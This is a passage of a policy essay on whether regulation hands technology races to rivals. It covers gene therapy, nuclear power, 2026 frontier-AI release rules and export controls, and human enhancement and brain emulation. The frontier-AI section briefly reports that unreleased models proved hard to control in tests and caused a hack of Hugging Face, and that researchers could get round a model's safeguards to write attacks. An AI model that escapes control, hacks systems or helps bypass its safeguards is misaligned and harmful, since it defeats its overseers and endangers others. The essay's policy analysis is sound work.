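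Gene therapy is mostly an example of a technology that arrived later and safer. *20 Years of Legislation*, a review of Australian gene technology law, reports that safer vectors became available from 2007 onward and lists later successes in haemophilia, sickle cell disease and inherited eye disease. Researchers would have needed better vectors under any rules, so oversight explains only part of the delay.

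Reactor designs also changed while few reactors were being built. Westinghouse's newer design relies on natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency, which reduces the need for operators to intervene. It also needs a steel shell five times as thick as the 1987 version, and Eash-Gates and colleagues found that this was the largest reason containment costs rose after 1987. They trace the change to the company's own research, which had several aims besides safety. Counting only the delay and the higher price leaves out the improvement in the design.

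For differential technology development, the most relevant outcome is that a different technology arrives first. If a restriction only moves the work abroad, the risky technology may arrive just as soon, under rules that the restricting country doesn't control. A delay that makes a technology safer could be worthwhile even if no rival technology gains from it.

### The burdens nobody wrote about

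Most of these cases are well known because a rival was visible. People rarely write the history of a burden that changed nothing, so a collection like this one probably overstates how often burdens matter. In the race model's main example, the favourite still arrives first 49% of the time despite a three-year halt, and few people would later study those halts as examples of a lost lead. Uneven oversight was judged decisive in two of the ten cases, but that share is therefore not an estimate of how often it decides races in general.

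Even in the famous cases, a few burdens changed little. UCSF's wait for a certified plasmid did not let Harvard overtake it, and embryonic stem cells reached a patient before iPS cells despite the federal limits. Stern also warns against generalising from the insulin race, because it came at an unusual moment in the history of gene splicing.

The selection can also hide large effects. If a rule discourages a technology so early that nobody learns what it could have done, historians cannot compare it with the technology that arrived first.

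A better approach is to list every rule change and see what followed each one. Rogers compiled every FDA reclassification from 1980 to 2015, which removes much of the bias towards famous cases. But the main analysis includes only device types for which companies had filed at least one application before the change. This sensibly excludes many devices that had never faced the full requirements. It would also exclude any type that the requirements had kept off the market, where the burden was greatest.

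The size of the effect is also unsettled. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* summarised an earlier version of the study, in which a move from Class III to Class II added about 15 patents and 2.3 new devices a year. In the 2025 version, the increases are 11.6 and 3.0. Both versions reported large gains from a low starting point. Fiedler described the earlier results on injuries as mixed and somewhat noisy.

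Even with a complete list, rivals could still influence the rules. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied American and British politics after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In the United States, fossil fuel companies increased their campaign contributions. Members of Congress who received more of this money than before became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a pattern that did not exist before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power.

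The companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds, so the contributions did not necessarily cause the votes. If the contributions did influence the votes, a strong industry could both win customers and help impose a heavier burden on its competitor. That burden would then seem to have affected the outcome more than it did, because the industry's strength would have contributed to both the rules and the outcome.

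### Technologies with real defects

Some technologies fell behind because they were dangerous, and lighter review might have caused more injuries instead of an earlier success. This argument is weak for embryo research, which is restricted on moral grounds and not because it endangers patients. It is much stronger for gene therapy. Jesse Gelsinger's disease was already mostly under control, so faster trials of the same adenovirus would have exposed similar patients to a serious risk for little benefit.

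SCID-X1 is a harder case because the disease is usually fatal. The retroviral treatment caused leukaemia in some children, but for a child without a matched donor it was probably still better than no treatment. Limiting it to patients with no other option, as the FDA's advisers recommended, avoids much of the harm without stopping the research.

The danger of lighter review also depends on how well people understand the technology. Rogers argues that easing review early, while companies are still discovering how a device can fail, may encourage innovation but raise risk. Once the failures are well understood, lighter review can bring in new companies without making the devices less safe. The same strict review may therefore be justified at first and wasteful ten years later.

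Officials could also make review more equal by treating the restricted technology's rival more strictly, a possibility the objection leaves out. With nuclear power and coal, stricter treatment of coal's air pollution would have narrowed the gap without relaxing any reactor rule. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline in reactor building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, though they warn against taking the figure literally. The American part, 141 million years, is especially doubtful because American utilities had placed their last reactor orders in 1978, before the accident.

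Building fewer new reactors can make nuclear power more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept reactors built before Chernobyl running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors were more likely to have accidents. They could not estimate how many meltdowns the slowdown in construction prevented, so its overall effect on nuclear safety is unknown.

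## Frontier AI: which kinds of development the current rules slow

Most of the earlier cases have a known winner. The race in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is still going on, and nearly all the rules took effect less than two years ago. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot some way behind.

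Which company is first can depend on whether the milestone is building a model with a certain ability or offering it to the public. Most current rules apply when a model is released, so they can delay a public launch while the company already uses the model internally.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework, 2026 | Strong hacking ability and a planned release | Offer the government access for up to 30 days beforehand |
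| US export-control letter, June 2026 | Access by any foreign national | Get a licence first |
| EU AI Act | Offering a model in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 training operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan, report incidents, summarise risks from internal use |
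| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |

The European and state laws don't require a company to get permission before releasing a model, although the European Commission can restrict or withdraw it afterwards.

### The American framework and the June withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed officials to build a classified test of hacking ability and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered". Developers can then give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners. The order states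 that it creates no mandatory licence. It sets no threshold for training compute, and a model dangerous only in another field, such as biology, would not meet its definition.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get round the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write attacks. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

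On 26 June a second letter allowed certain partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included detecting and fixing security risks, according to DW. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

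The order rested on a new legal position that remote use of a model is an export. The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. The company maintained that the weakness was minor and that other models shared it. If so, companies whose models had the same weakness faced very different burdens. S&P Global (2026) reports that an official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that none needed to.

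On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the export controls on Anthropic's models implicitly threatened every other developer. That is a fair description of the summer, but it is harder to tell whether the system still works this way, because nobody outside it can read the rules.

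Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Two months later, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

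Secrecy adds to the burden of review because a company can't plan for a rule it hasn't seen. It could also make oversight uneven in a way that none of the earlier cases did. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, but it gives no example of this happening.

### Models that stay inside the company

An AI company can get lighter review by not releasing its model, whereas a gene therapy company that wanted it had to move its first trials to China.

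Developers already use unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. Anthropic described one such model, "Model 2", in a risk report in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it appeared more powerful than Mythos, and that the company used it heavily for coding and generating data and had no plans to release it. By May, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. A 30-day wait before release does not slow this work, because a model can help build its successor without ever being released.

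AI companies may keep more of their models internal in future. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. It reports that staff are discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all, because the strongest models have been hard to control in tests.

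None of this shows that release rules are leading companies to keep models in-house. The staff in Mills's account are worried about safety, not government review, and Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release. Companies already use models heavily in-house, but the claim that reviewing releases will increase this use is a prediction. Companies also have a strong reason to release their models, because an unreleased model earns no subscription revenue, though they might still make money from one by selling products built with it.

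Unreleased models can also cause harm. Mills says they caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

California's law deals with internal use most directly. Large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months, but they don't have to wait for an answer. The EU's duties begin when a model goes on the market, and the Act's preamble excludes a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes and doesn't affect other people's rights. The export-control letter restricted internal use most. For two weeks it barred Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States from using the named models without a licence. This may have slowed the company's research, but no public figures show by how much.

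### Gains made after training

Developers can improve a finished model by training it further, connecting it to tools, or letting it work longer on each answer. California counts further training towards its threshold, and the EU broadly does too, but neither counts the computing power a model uses while answering. This probably makes little difference for the leading companies, whose models are large enough to be covered anyway, but it matters more for smaller models that start below the threshold.

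DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows how capable a model can be while staying below the EU and California thresholds for training compute. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. For the base model behind R1, that is 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The further training that turned it into R1 added only about a twentieth of that amount, judging by DeepSeek's own cost figures. The total is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

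*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the gap was smallest at about the time DeepSeek's R1 appeared. A compute threshold would not have covered the open model that came closest to the leading closed ones. The European Commission can apply the stricter duties to individual models below the threshold, but it would first have to identify them.

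The American test measures ability directly, which avoids this problem in principle. But the order ties government access to a planned release and does not provide for retesting a model that later improves. The unpublished framework may fill that gap. Tests of ability can also stop detecting improvement. In its report on Model 2, Anthropic admitted it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' abilities.

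Some developers will probably stay just under a threshold on purpose, but so far this is only a prediction. R1 is not evidence for it, because DeepSeek had good commercial reasons to save computing power.

### Open-weight models and developers abroad

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines. Before release, such a model is subject to many of the same rules as a closed one. The EU excuses open-source developers from some paperwork unless the model falls under its stricter duties.

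The larger difference between closed and open-weight models comes after release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw Fable because customers reached it through the company's servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Congress and the agencies may struggle to find other tools. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate these models.

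The June withdrawal therefore gave customers a reason to prefer open weights. A foreign business that depends on an American model might decide that a slightly weaker one is safer if no government can switch it off. That seems plausible, but the only evidence so far is one lawsuit, which an American company with employees in Canada brought to regain access to Fable 5.

The closed developers have an interest in this question too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and notes that they stand to gain if those models face more scrutiny. The warnings may still be right, but officials who act on them would be taking advice from competitors of the open-weight developers.

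The American framework does not cover developers in other countries, but they still face some review. The EU's duties apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever it is based. Since 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment, concerned largely with political content, and then register generative AI services offered to its public. It exempts research and internal use. American controls on chip exports also burden Chinese developers, probably more than a 30-day review would burden American ones. Comparing only the rules for models would give the wrong answer about which country's developers are slowed more.

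### Does review hand the lead to careless developers?

The best-known argument against regulating frontier AI accepts that the technology is dangerous. It needs four premises.

1. Review burdens careful developers more than careless ones.
2. The extra delay is longer than the careful developers' lead.
3. A careless developer is ready to take their place.
4. Whoever leads largely determines how safe the technology turns out to be.

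If all four hold, regulating careful developers makes everybody less safe.

The claim about unequal burdens is partly true. A voluntary framework burdens cooperative companies most, whereas the EU and California laws apply regardless of a developer's attitude. But it is hard to tell which developers are careful. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious of the two, said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treats this as a reversal of roles. OpenAI chose to delay Astra, so repealing every rule would not have prevented the delay.

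The premise about delay looks weakest. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for clearance. The framework allows for up to 30 days. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the closed leaders are all much longer:

| Source | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
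| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, historical range | 6–18 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on questions they have seen. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the lag is also a rough measure of the American lead over China.

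A 30-day wait would shorten a four-month lead to about three months. If the company kept working on its next model during each wait, every release would come a month later than it otherwise would have, but the delays would not accumulate. The measured lag compares only released models, so the real American lead is longer than the table suggests unless Chinese companies are holding back equally strong unreleased models.

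OpenAI and Anthropic may be only weeks apart, so a review of one company could easily change which releases first. That would matter to their investors, but it would affect safety only if one company were much more careless than the other, and the events of August make that hard to judge.

There is some direct evidence that a rival will step in. Early in 2026 the Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, so it is a doubtful example of a careless developer. Anthropic also kept its technical position, though it lost a customer.

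The consultancy Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) applied the argument to international competition, warning on 30 June that American limits could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals win. Anthropic announced the end of the most severe limits the same day, so events have not really tested the forecast.

The last premise, that the leader decides how safe AI becomes, is the least tested. In the earlier cases, being first often mattered little unless lock-in preserved the lead. AI may have a source of lock-in, because a company can use its best model to build the next one. An analyst quoted by Axios expected that if Anthropic did not pause its internal work while others slowed down, it would most likely be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If that is right, a rule that delays releases but does not restrict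 internal work would do little to shrink the leader's advantage.

It is unclear whether the lead is growing. By the measure in *How far behind are open models?*, it has grown since January 2025, when the gap was smallest. But Interconnects describes the lag of open models as remarkably stable over the longer run, which would not be expected if being ahead helped a developer get further ahead. Any such effect might also appear first in unreleased models. A careless developer in second place still releases its model some months later, so keeping a careful company ahead reduces the danger only if somebody uses those months well.

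### Europe's lag and rules that bind everyone

Opponents of regulation most often cite Europe, which regulates technology heavily and has few leading AI companies. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the law professor Anu Bradford disputes that regulation is the cause. Like Vinals Musquera and Brennen, she points to Europe's fragmented market and shallow capital markets. She also cites harsh bankruptcy laws that discourage risk and a failure to attract enough skilled migrants.

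The AI Act can't have caused Europe's lag, since its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when the American companies were already far ahead. Those duties also apply to American companies that sell in Europe. Bradford convincingly explains how Europe fell behind, but the explanation applies less to a close race, where even a small burden can matter. Small European developers may also find the duties harder to meet, as small firms did under the GDPR.

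Another answer is to regulate all the competitors at once. In the race model, halting both sides for the same period leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Some of the companies want something like this. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for binding regulation. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's warning that without global coordination, developers and governments will make safety decisions under competitive pressure.

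How much such a rule would even out oversight depends on whether it applies when a model is released or when it is trained. A rule on releases, even if many countries adopted it, would still favour companies that can afford to keep their best models for internal use. A limit on training would cover both internal and open-weight models, but governments would need some way to check what happens in one another's data centres, and the limit could still fail to cover gains made after training.

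A rule for American developers alone is much easier to pass. The Center for American Progress names two bills before Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Such a rule would remove the unevenness in oversight between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not between them and Moonshot. But on present estimates, an open-weight rival would catch up only if the rule delayed American releases by at least four months, and perhaps by more than eight.

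## Human enhancement and brain emulation as alternatives to frontier AI

Some philosophers and AI researchers would prefer humanity to become more intelligent, by enhancing people or copying human brains onto computers, before it builds superintelligent machines. These alternatives involve embryos, brain surgery or brain tissue, which many governments regulate closely, while an AI company can usually train a new model without anyone's approval. If enhancement is the safer route, strict review of medicine may be helping a more dangerous technology arrive first.

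The milestone here is research ability well beyond that of today's best scientists.

### The case for smarter people first

The best-known source on these alternatives is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In an article, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom suggested that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be to enhance human thinking first, for example by genetic engineering. He did not expect enhanced people to keep up with machines. He thought enhancement would probably bring AI forward, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. But he thought the change would go better if more competent people oversaw it, even if it came somewhat earlier.

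Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more urgent case for human enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people are nowhere near solving the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI pursue goals its makers would endorse, and that researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that sounds convincing, much as alchemists couldn't tell whether they were close to making gold. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own mistakes well enough to tell the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure that enhancement would work but think it deserves far more investment.

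Brain emulation would copy a human mind instead of improving one. In Bostrom's description, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them under microscopes. Software then traces the connections between neurons, and a computer runs a model of the whole network. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter of his book, lists three hoped-for advantages over other AI: people would better understand how such a mind performs, it would inherit human values, and it might replace human labour more gradually.

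Each advantage is doubtful. Nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave, and a copy could be good enough to do useful work without being accurate enough to keep the original's values. Research on emulation could also lead to AI that borrows methods from the brain without anyone fully understanding it. And people with emulations might still build superintelligent AI, which would add a second dangerous transition to the first.

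Beren (2025), a critic of enhancement, makes the clearest complaint about medical regulation. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* describes clinical work as "vastly more regulated" than AI. A medical breakthrough can take years or decades to reach wide use, while a company can deploy a new AI model within days. Beren also called the AI industry essentially unregulated. That is less true now that Europe and some American states have rules for frontier models, but medicine is still much more heavily regulated.

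### Whether smarter people would be safer

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people would pose no major alignment problem, because they would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. They do worry about a power grab, so they propose starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing intelligence slowly and putting the researchers in a well-designed institution.

Beren thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Humans are known to scheme, and power tends to corrupt them. Developers can copy an AI, test it in simulations, return it to an earlier version and read at least some of its reasoning, but they can't do any of this with a person. Experiments on people would also be far slower, since it takes about 20 years to see how a child turns out.

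The disagreement is partly about scale. Beren imagines a new population with IQs of up to 300 or more. At $100,000 each, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million such children. Yudkowsky and Soares want a small group only modestly smarter than the best existing scientists. Beren's objections are much stronger against the larger plan, since a society could monitor a few hundred unusually clever researchers but might come to depend on millions of them. The smaller plan should also be easier to carry out because it requires less genetic change.

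Other critics object to the methods. The Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely told Stein (2025) that the Silicon Valley habit of moving fast and breaking things is especially dangerous in reproduction, because "the things you are breaking are babies". A child can't consent to having its genes edited, and neither can the descendants who inherit the change. If the procedures were expensive, they could also give the children of rich parents a further advantage. Consent is also a practical problem for the safety plan, because a child selected for research ability may grow up to prefer another career.

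### Embryo selection

Fertility treatment often produces several embryos. *Embryo selection* for intelligence means testing each embryo's DNA, predicting its IQ from many small genetic differences and implanting the one with the highest predicted IQ.

The expected gain from embryo selection depends on how well the test predicts IQ and how many embryos there are. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points across the population. If a test captures a third of the variation in IQ, and siblings differ in about half of that, its predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1/3) × √(1/2), or about 6 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the couple's mean. The gain is therefore about 9 points, which matches the upper limit in Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated 11.5 points in *Embryo Selection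 for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) because they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos.

Most couples would gain less, since they often have only a few usable embryos. Selecting the best of three would add about 5 points with the same test, and under 3 points if the test captures a tenth of the variation.

Small gains in average IQ can still produce many more exceptional people. About 96,000 American births in 2023 resulted from IVF, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). If those children resembled the general population, about three would have an IQ above 160. Raising their average by 9 points would increase that to about 32. That might help a small research field, but it wouldn't produce people more capable than Einstein.

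Larger gains would require repeated selection. Scientists would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, make embryos, select the best, and repeat the process with stem cells from those embryos. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten rounds could add up to about 130 IQ points. But Beren notes that scientists have made eggs and sperm from stem cells only in mice, and that predictions based on ordinary people may fail for combinations of genes nobody has ever had.

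Review does little to slow ordinary embryo selection in the United States, where companies can sell embryo tests without federal approval. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics announced a $5,999 service that included intelligence among the traits it would "optimise", although Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* dismissed this as marketing that tramples over legitimate science. Britain allows embryo testing only for approved serious conditions, so lighter rules would allow more selection there. But even under the lighter American rules, selection can currently add a few IQ points at best.

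### Heritable editing

Gene editing could in principle add a useful variant that neither parent carries. Clinicians would inject the editing molecules into an egg along with the sperm, so that the change would reach every cell of the child, including its own eggs or sperm.

The American rule on heritable embryo editing is unusual because it prevents review altogether. Since 2015 Congress has used annual spending bills to stop the FDA from accepting any application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic change, so the agency's usual 30-day review of a first human trial never begins, however good the safety evidence is. When a House subcommittee chairman dropped the bar from a draft bill in 2019, colleagues persuaded him to accept its return as a safeguard until other committees could write a proper policy. Representative Nita Lowey said the bar amounted to a "blanket denial", according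 to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019).

In June 2026, the House passed a bill for the 2027 fiscal year with the same bar on heritable editing. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the committee behind the bill also asked the FDA to make early human trials easier to start, so the bar didn't reflect a general preference for stricter review. Privately funded laboratories can still edit embryos, within the 14-day limit that most researchers observe, but they can't use the edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

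Several companies hope to change that. Three American start-ups with such ambitions became public in 2025, and two have already closed.

| Company | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Preventive, San Francisco | Researching how to prevent disease before birth |
| Manhattan Genomics, New York | Closed in March |
| Bootstrap Bio, California | Closed in late 2025 |
| Origin Genomics, New York | Testing gene repair in cells |

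Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, blamed its closure on a conflict between the founders and then started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease genes outweigh the risks. A *Wired* report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable editing, attributes the two closures to money problems and internal conflict. Neither explanation includes the legal bar, though it may have discouraged investors.

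Editing even a single gene in an embryo poses serious technical problems. The edit often changes some cells and not others, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing. An embryo can therefore pass the test while other cells carry a harmful mistake. Newer editing methods cause fewer errors. In one recent study of ordinary body cells, fewer than one edit in 500 caused an unintended insertion or deletion. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who helped launch another embryo company, told Undark that a well-funded start-up could solve the testing problem for specific conditions within a few years.

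Intelligence is much harder to increase by gene editing, because it depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Researchers would have to know which variants cause higher intelligence rather than merely occur alongside it, and then safely make many edits in one embryo.

The medical market for embryo editing is also a poor route to enhancement. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can select a healthy embryo instead of editing one. Undark cites an estimate that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year, though thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa might benefit because of sickle cell disease. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the biotech founder Max Berry concluded that heritable editing is only useful for enhancement. A regulator would find enhancement much harder to approve, since it would expose a healthy embryo to all the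 risks of editing with no disease to cure.

Removing the federal bar would probably bring the first American trial forward. Undark reports that some observers also fear a company might relocate to a country with weaker laws. But other restrictions would remain. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the most precise editing methods, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. Three industry bodies for cell and gene therapy have also called for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Even a successful trial next year would address a disease rather than enhancement, and any enhanced child would take years to grow up.

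### Brain implants

Implants avoid that wait because surgeons can put them into adults. The most advanced ones record brain signals through fine electrodes, which lets paralysed people type or move a cursor by thinking about it.

A brain implant that controls a computer is a great help to someone who can't use their hands, but a healthy scientist can already use a keyboard. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about putting information into the brain, which a screen already does well. To be more useful than reading, an implant would have to deliver knowledge in the form the brain stores it, and nobody knows what that form is. The hardware is limited too. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, notes that electrode arrays usually record up to about 1,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at a time and damage tissue when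 inserted. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, also considers linking brains to organoids, small pieces of laboratory-grown brain tissue, but that idea is at an even earlier stage.

A company needs the FDA's permission to test an implant in people, and it normally needs premarket approval to sell a permanent high-risk device. The agency rejected the first application from Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, in 2022. It allowed a trial in May 2023, and the first patient received an implant in January 2024. Review therefore delayed the company by roughly a year, though some of the safety work would have been necessary anyway.

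Enhancement would be harder to justify than treatment. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept brain surgery for the chance to communicate, while a healthy volunteer has much more to lose and, at present, almost nothing to gain. The main obstacle for now is that no implant clearly improves healthy people's thinking. If one did, the rules could become the main obstacle.

### Brain emulation

Researchers have made basic models of all the neurons in a worm, a young zebrafish and a fruit fly. In 2024 a Berkeley team used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain to reproduce its response to sugar. The model's activity roughly matched that of real flies, but the model couldn't reproduce flight, learning or courtship. Another team simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 processors. They had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan, and the simulation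 ran at 1/120th the speed of a real brain.

Mapping the brain's wiring is becoming much cheaper. A 2023 report estimated that checking a map of the mouse brain by hand would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks a complete map could take about five years and $100 million, thanks to software that traces neurons, protein labels that distinguish them, and a gel that enlarges tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see the connections.

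Emulating a brain also requires data on how its neurons behave. No team has recorded every neuron in an adult animal's brain, even in a worm with about 300 neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) points out that most existing models also leave out the changes in connections that allow a brain to learn. Without these changes, an emulated scientist couldn't form new memories and would be of little use.

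Schons, who led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.), expects a human brain emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s at best, with a margin of error of 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says it is probably a few decades away. The first emulation would combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of a particular trusted person.

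No agency licenses brain emulation itself, but researchers need ethics approval for animal experiments, consent from people who donate their brains, and permission for any surgery on living patients. Schons mentions ethical limits on human tissue as a constraint but gives much more weight to the slow work of preparing and scanning tissue. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, expects questions of informed consent and fair access to grow as the technology reaches patients.

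Emulation and AI differ more in funding than in review. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that fewer than 500 people work on emulation, with funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. Running an emulated brain would also be expensive. The memo's central estimate is that each one would need 20,000 advanced AI chips, so all the AI computing power it projects worldwide by the end of 2027 could run only 5,000.

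### The 25-year wait

A child selected or edited today needs about 25 years to become a researcher. If advanced AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, as in the race model, and the average wait is *m* years, the chance that it has not arrived after 25 years is e^(−25/m). This is 0.7% for an average wait of 5 years and 37% for an average wait of 25 years.

Forecasters usually give a median date instead of an average wait. If the yearly chance is constant, the median wait is about 69% of the average.

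| Forecast | Median wait (years) | Average wait (years) | Chance AI is absent after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, 2026: by 2030 | 4 | 6 | 1% |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*: 5–10 years | 7.5 | 11 | 10% |
| Erdil, 2026: 2040 | 13.5 | 19 | 28% |
| Survey cited by Bostrom, 2014: 2050 | 36 | 52 | 62% |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, but he gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

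These forecasts concern different milestones. The survey, for instance, asked only about AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Treating the forecasts as medians with a constant yearly chance is also a simplification. Still, the change since 2014 is large. When Bostrom recommended enhancing people first, a child born that year, now about 12, had a reasonable chance of growing up before advanced AI arrived.

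Starting a research career at 18 would help only a little. If AI takes 5 years to arrive on average, the chance that it has still not arrived by then rises from 0.7% to 2.7%. McAleese (2022) warned in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that if AI progressed quickly, the first enhanced researchers would probably come too late. The forum discussion *New cause area human intelligence amplification* includes the opposite proposal of making AI safe first and then using it to develop enhancement.

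Mass human enhancement is decades too slow for lighter review to make it likely to arrive before frontier AI. Beren expects the full programme to take at least 40 years: 15–30 years of biotechnology, 20 years of childhood and some further years of research. If lighter rules saved five of those years, the chance of finishing before AI would rise from 0.03% to 0.09%, again assuming that AI takes an average of 5 years to arrive.

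Implants are the only one of the four for which lighter review could matter under forecasts that AI will arrive soon. Suppose an implant that made scientists much more capable were eight years away, though nothing in current research suggests this, and review accounted for two of those years. Removing the review would raise the implant's chance of arriving before AI from 20% to 30%.

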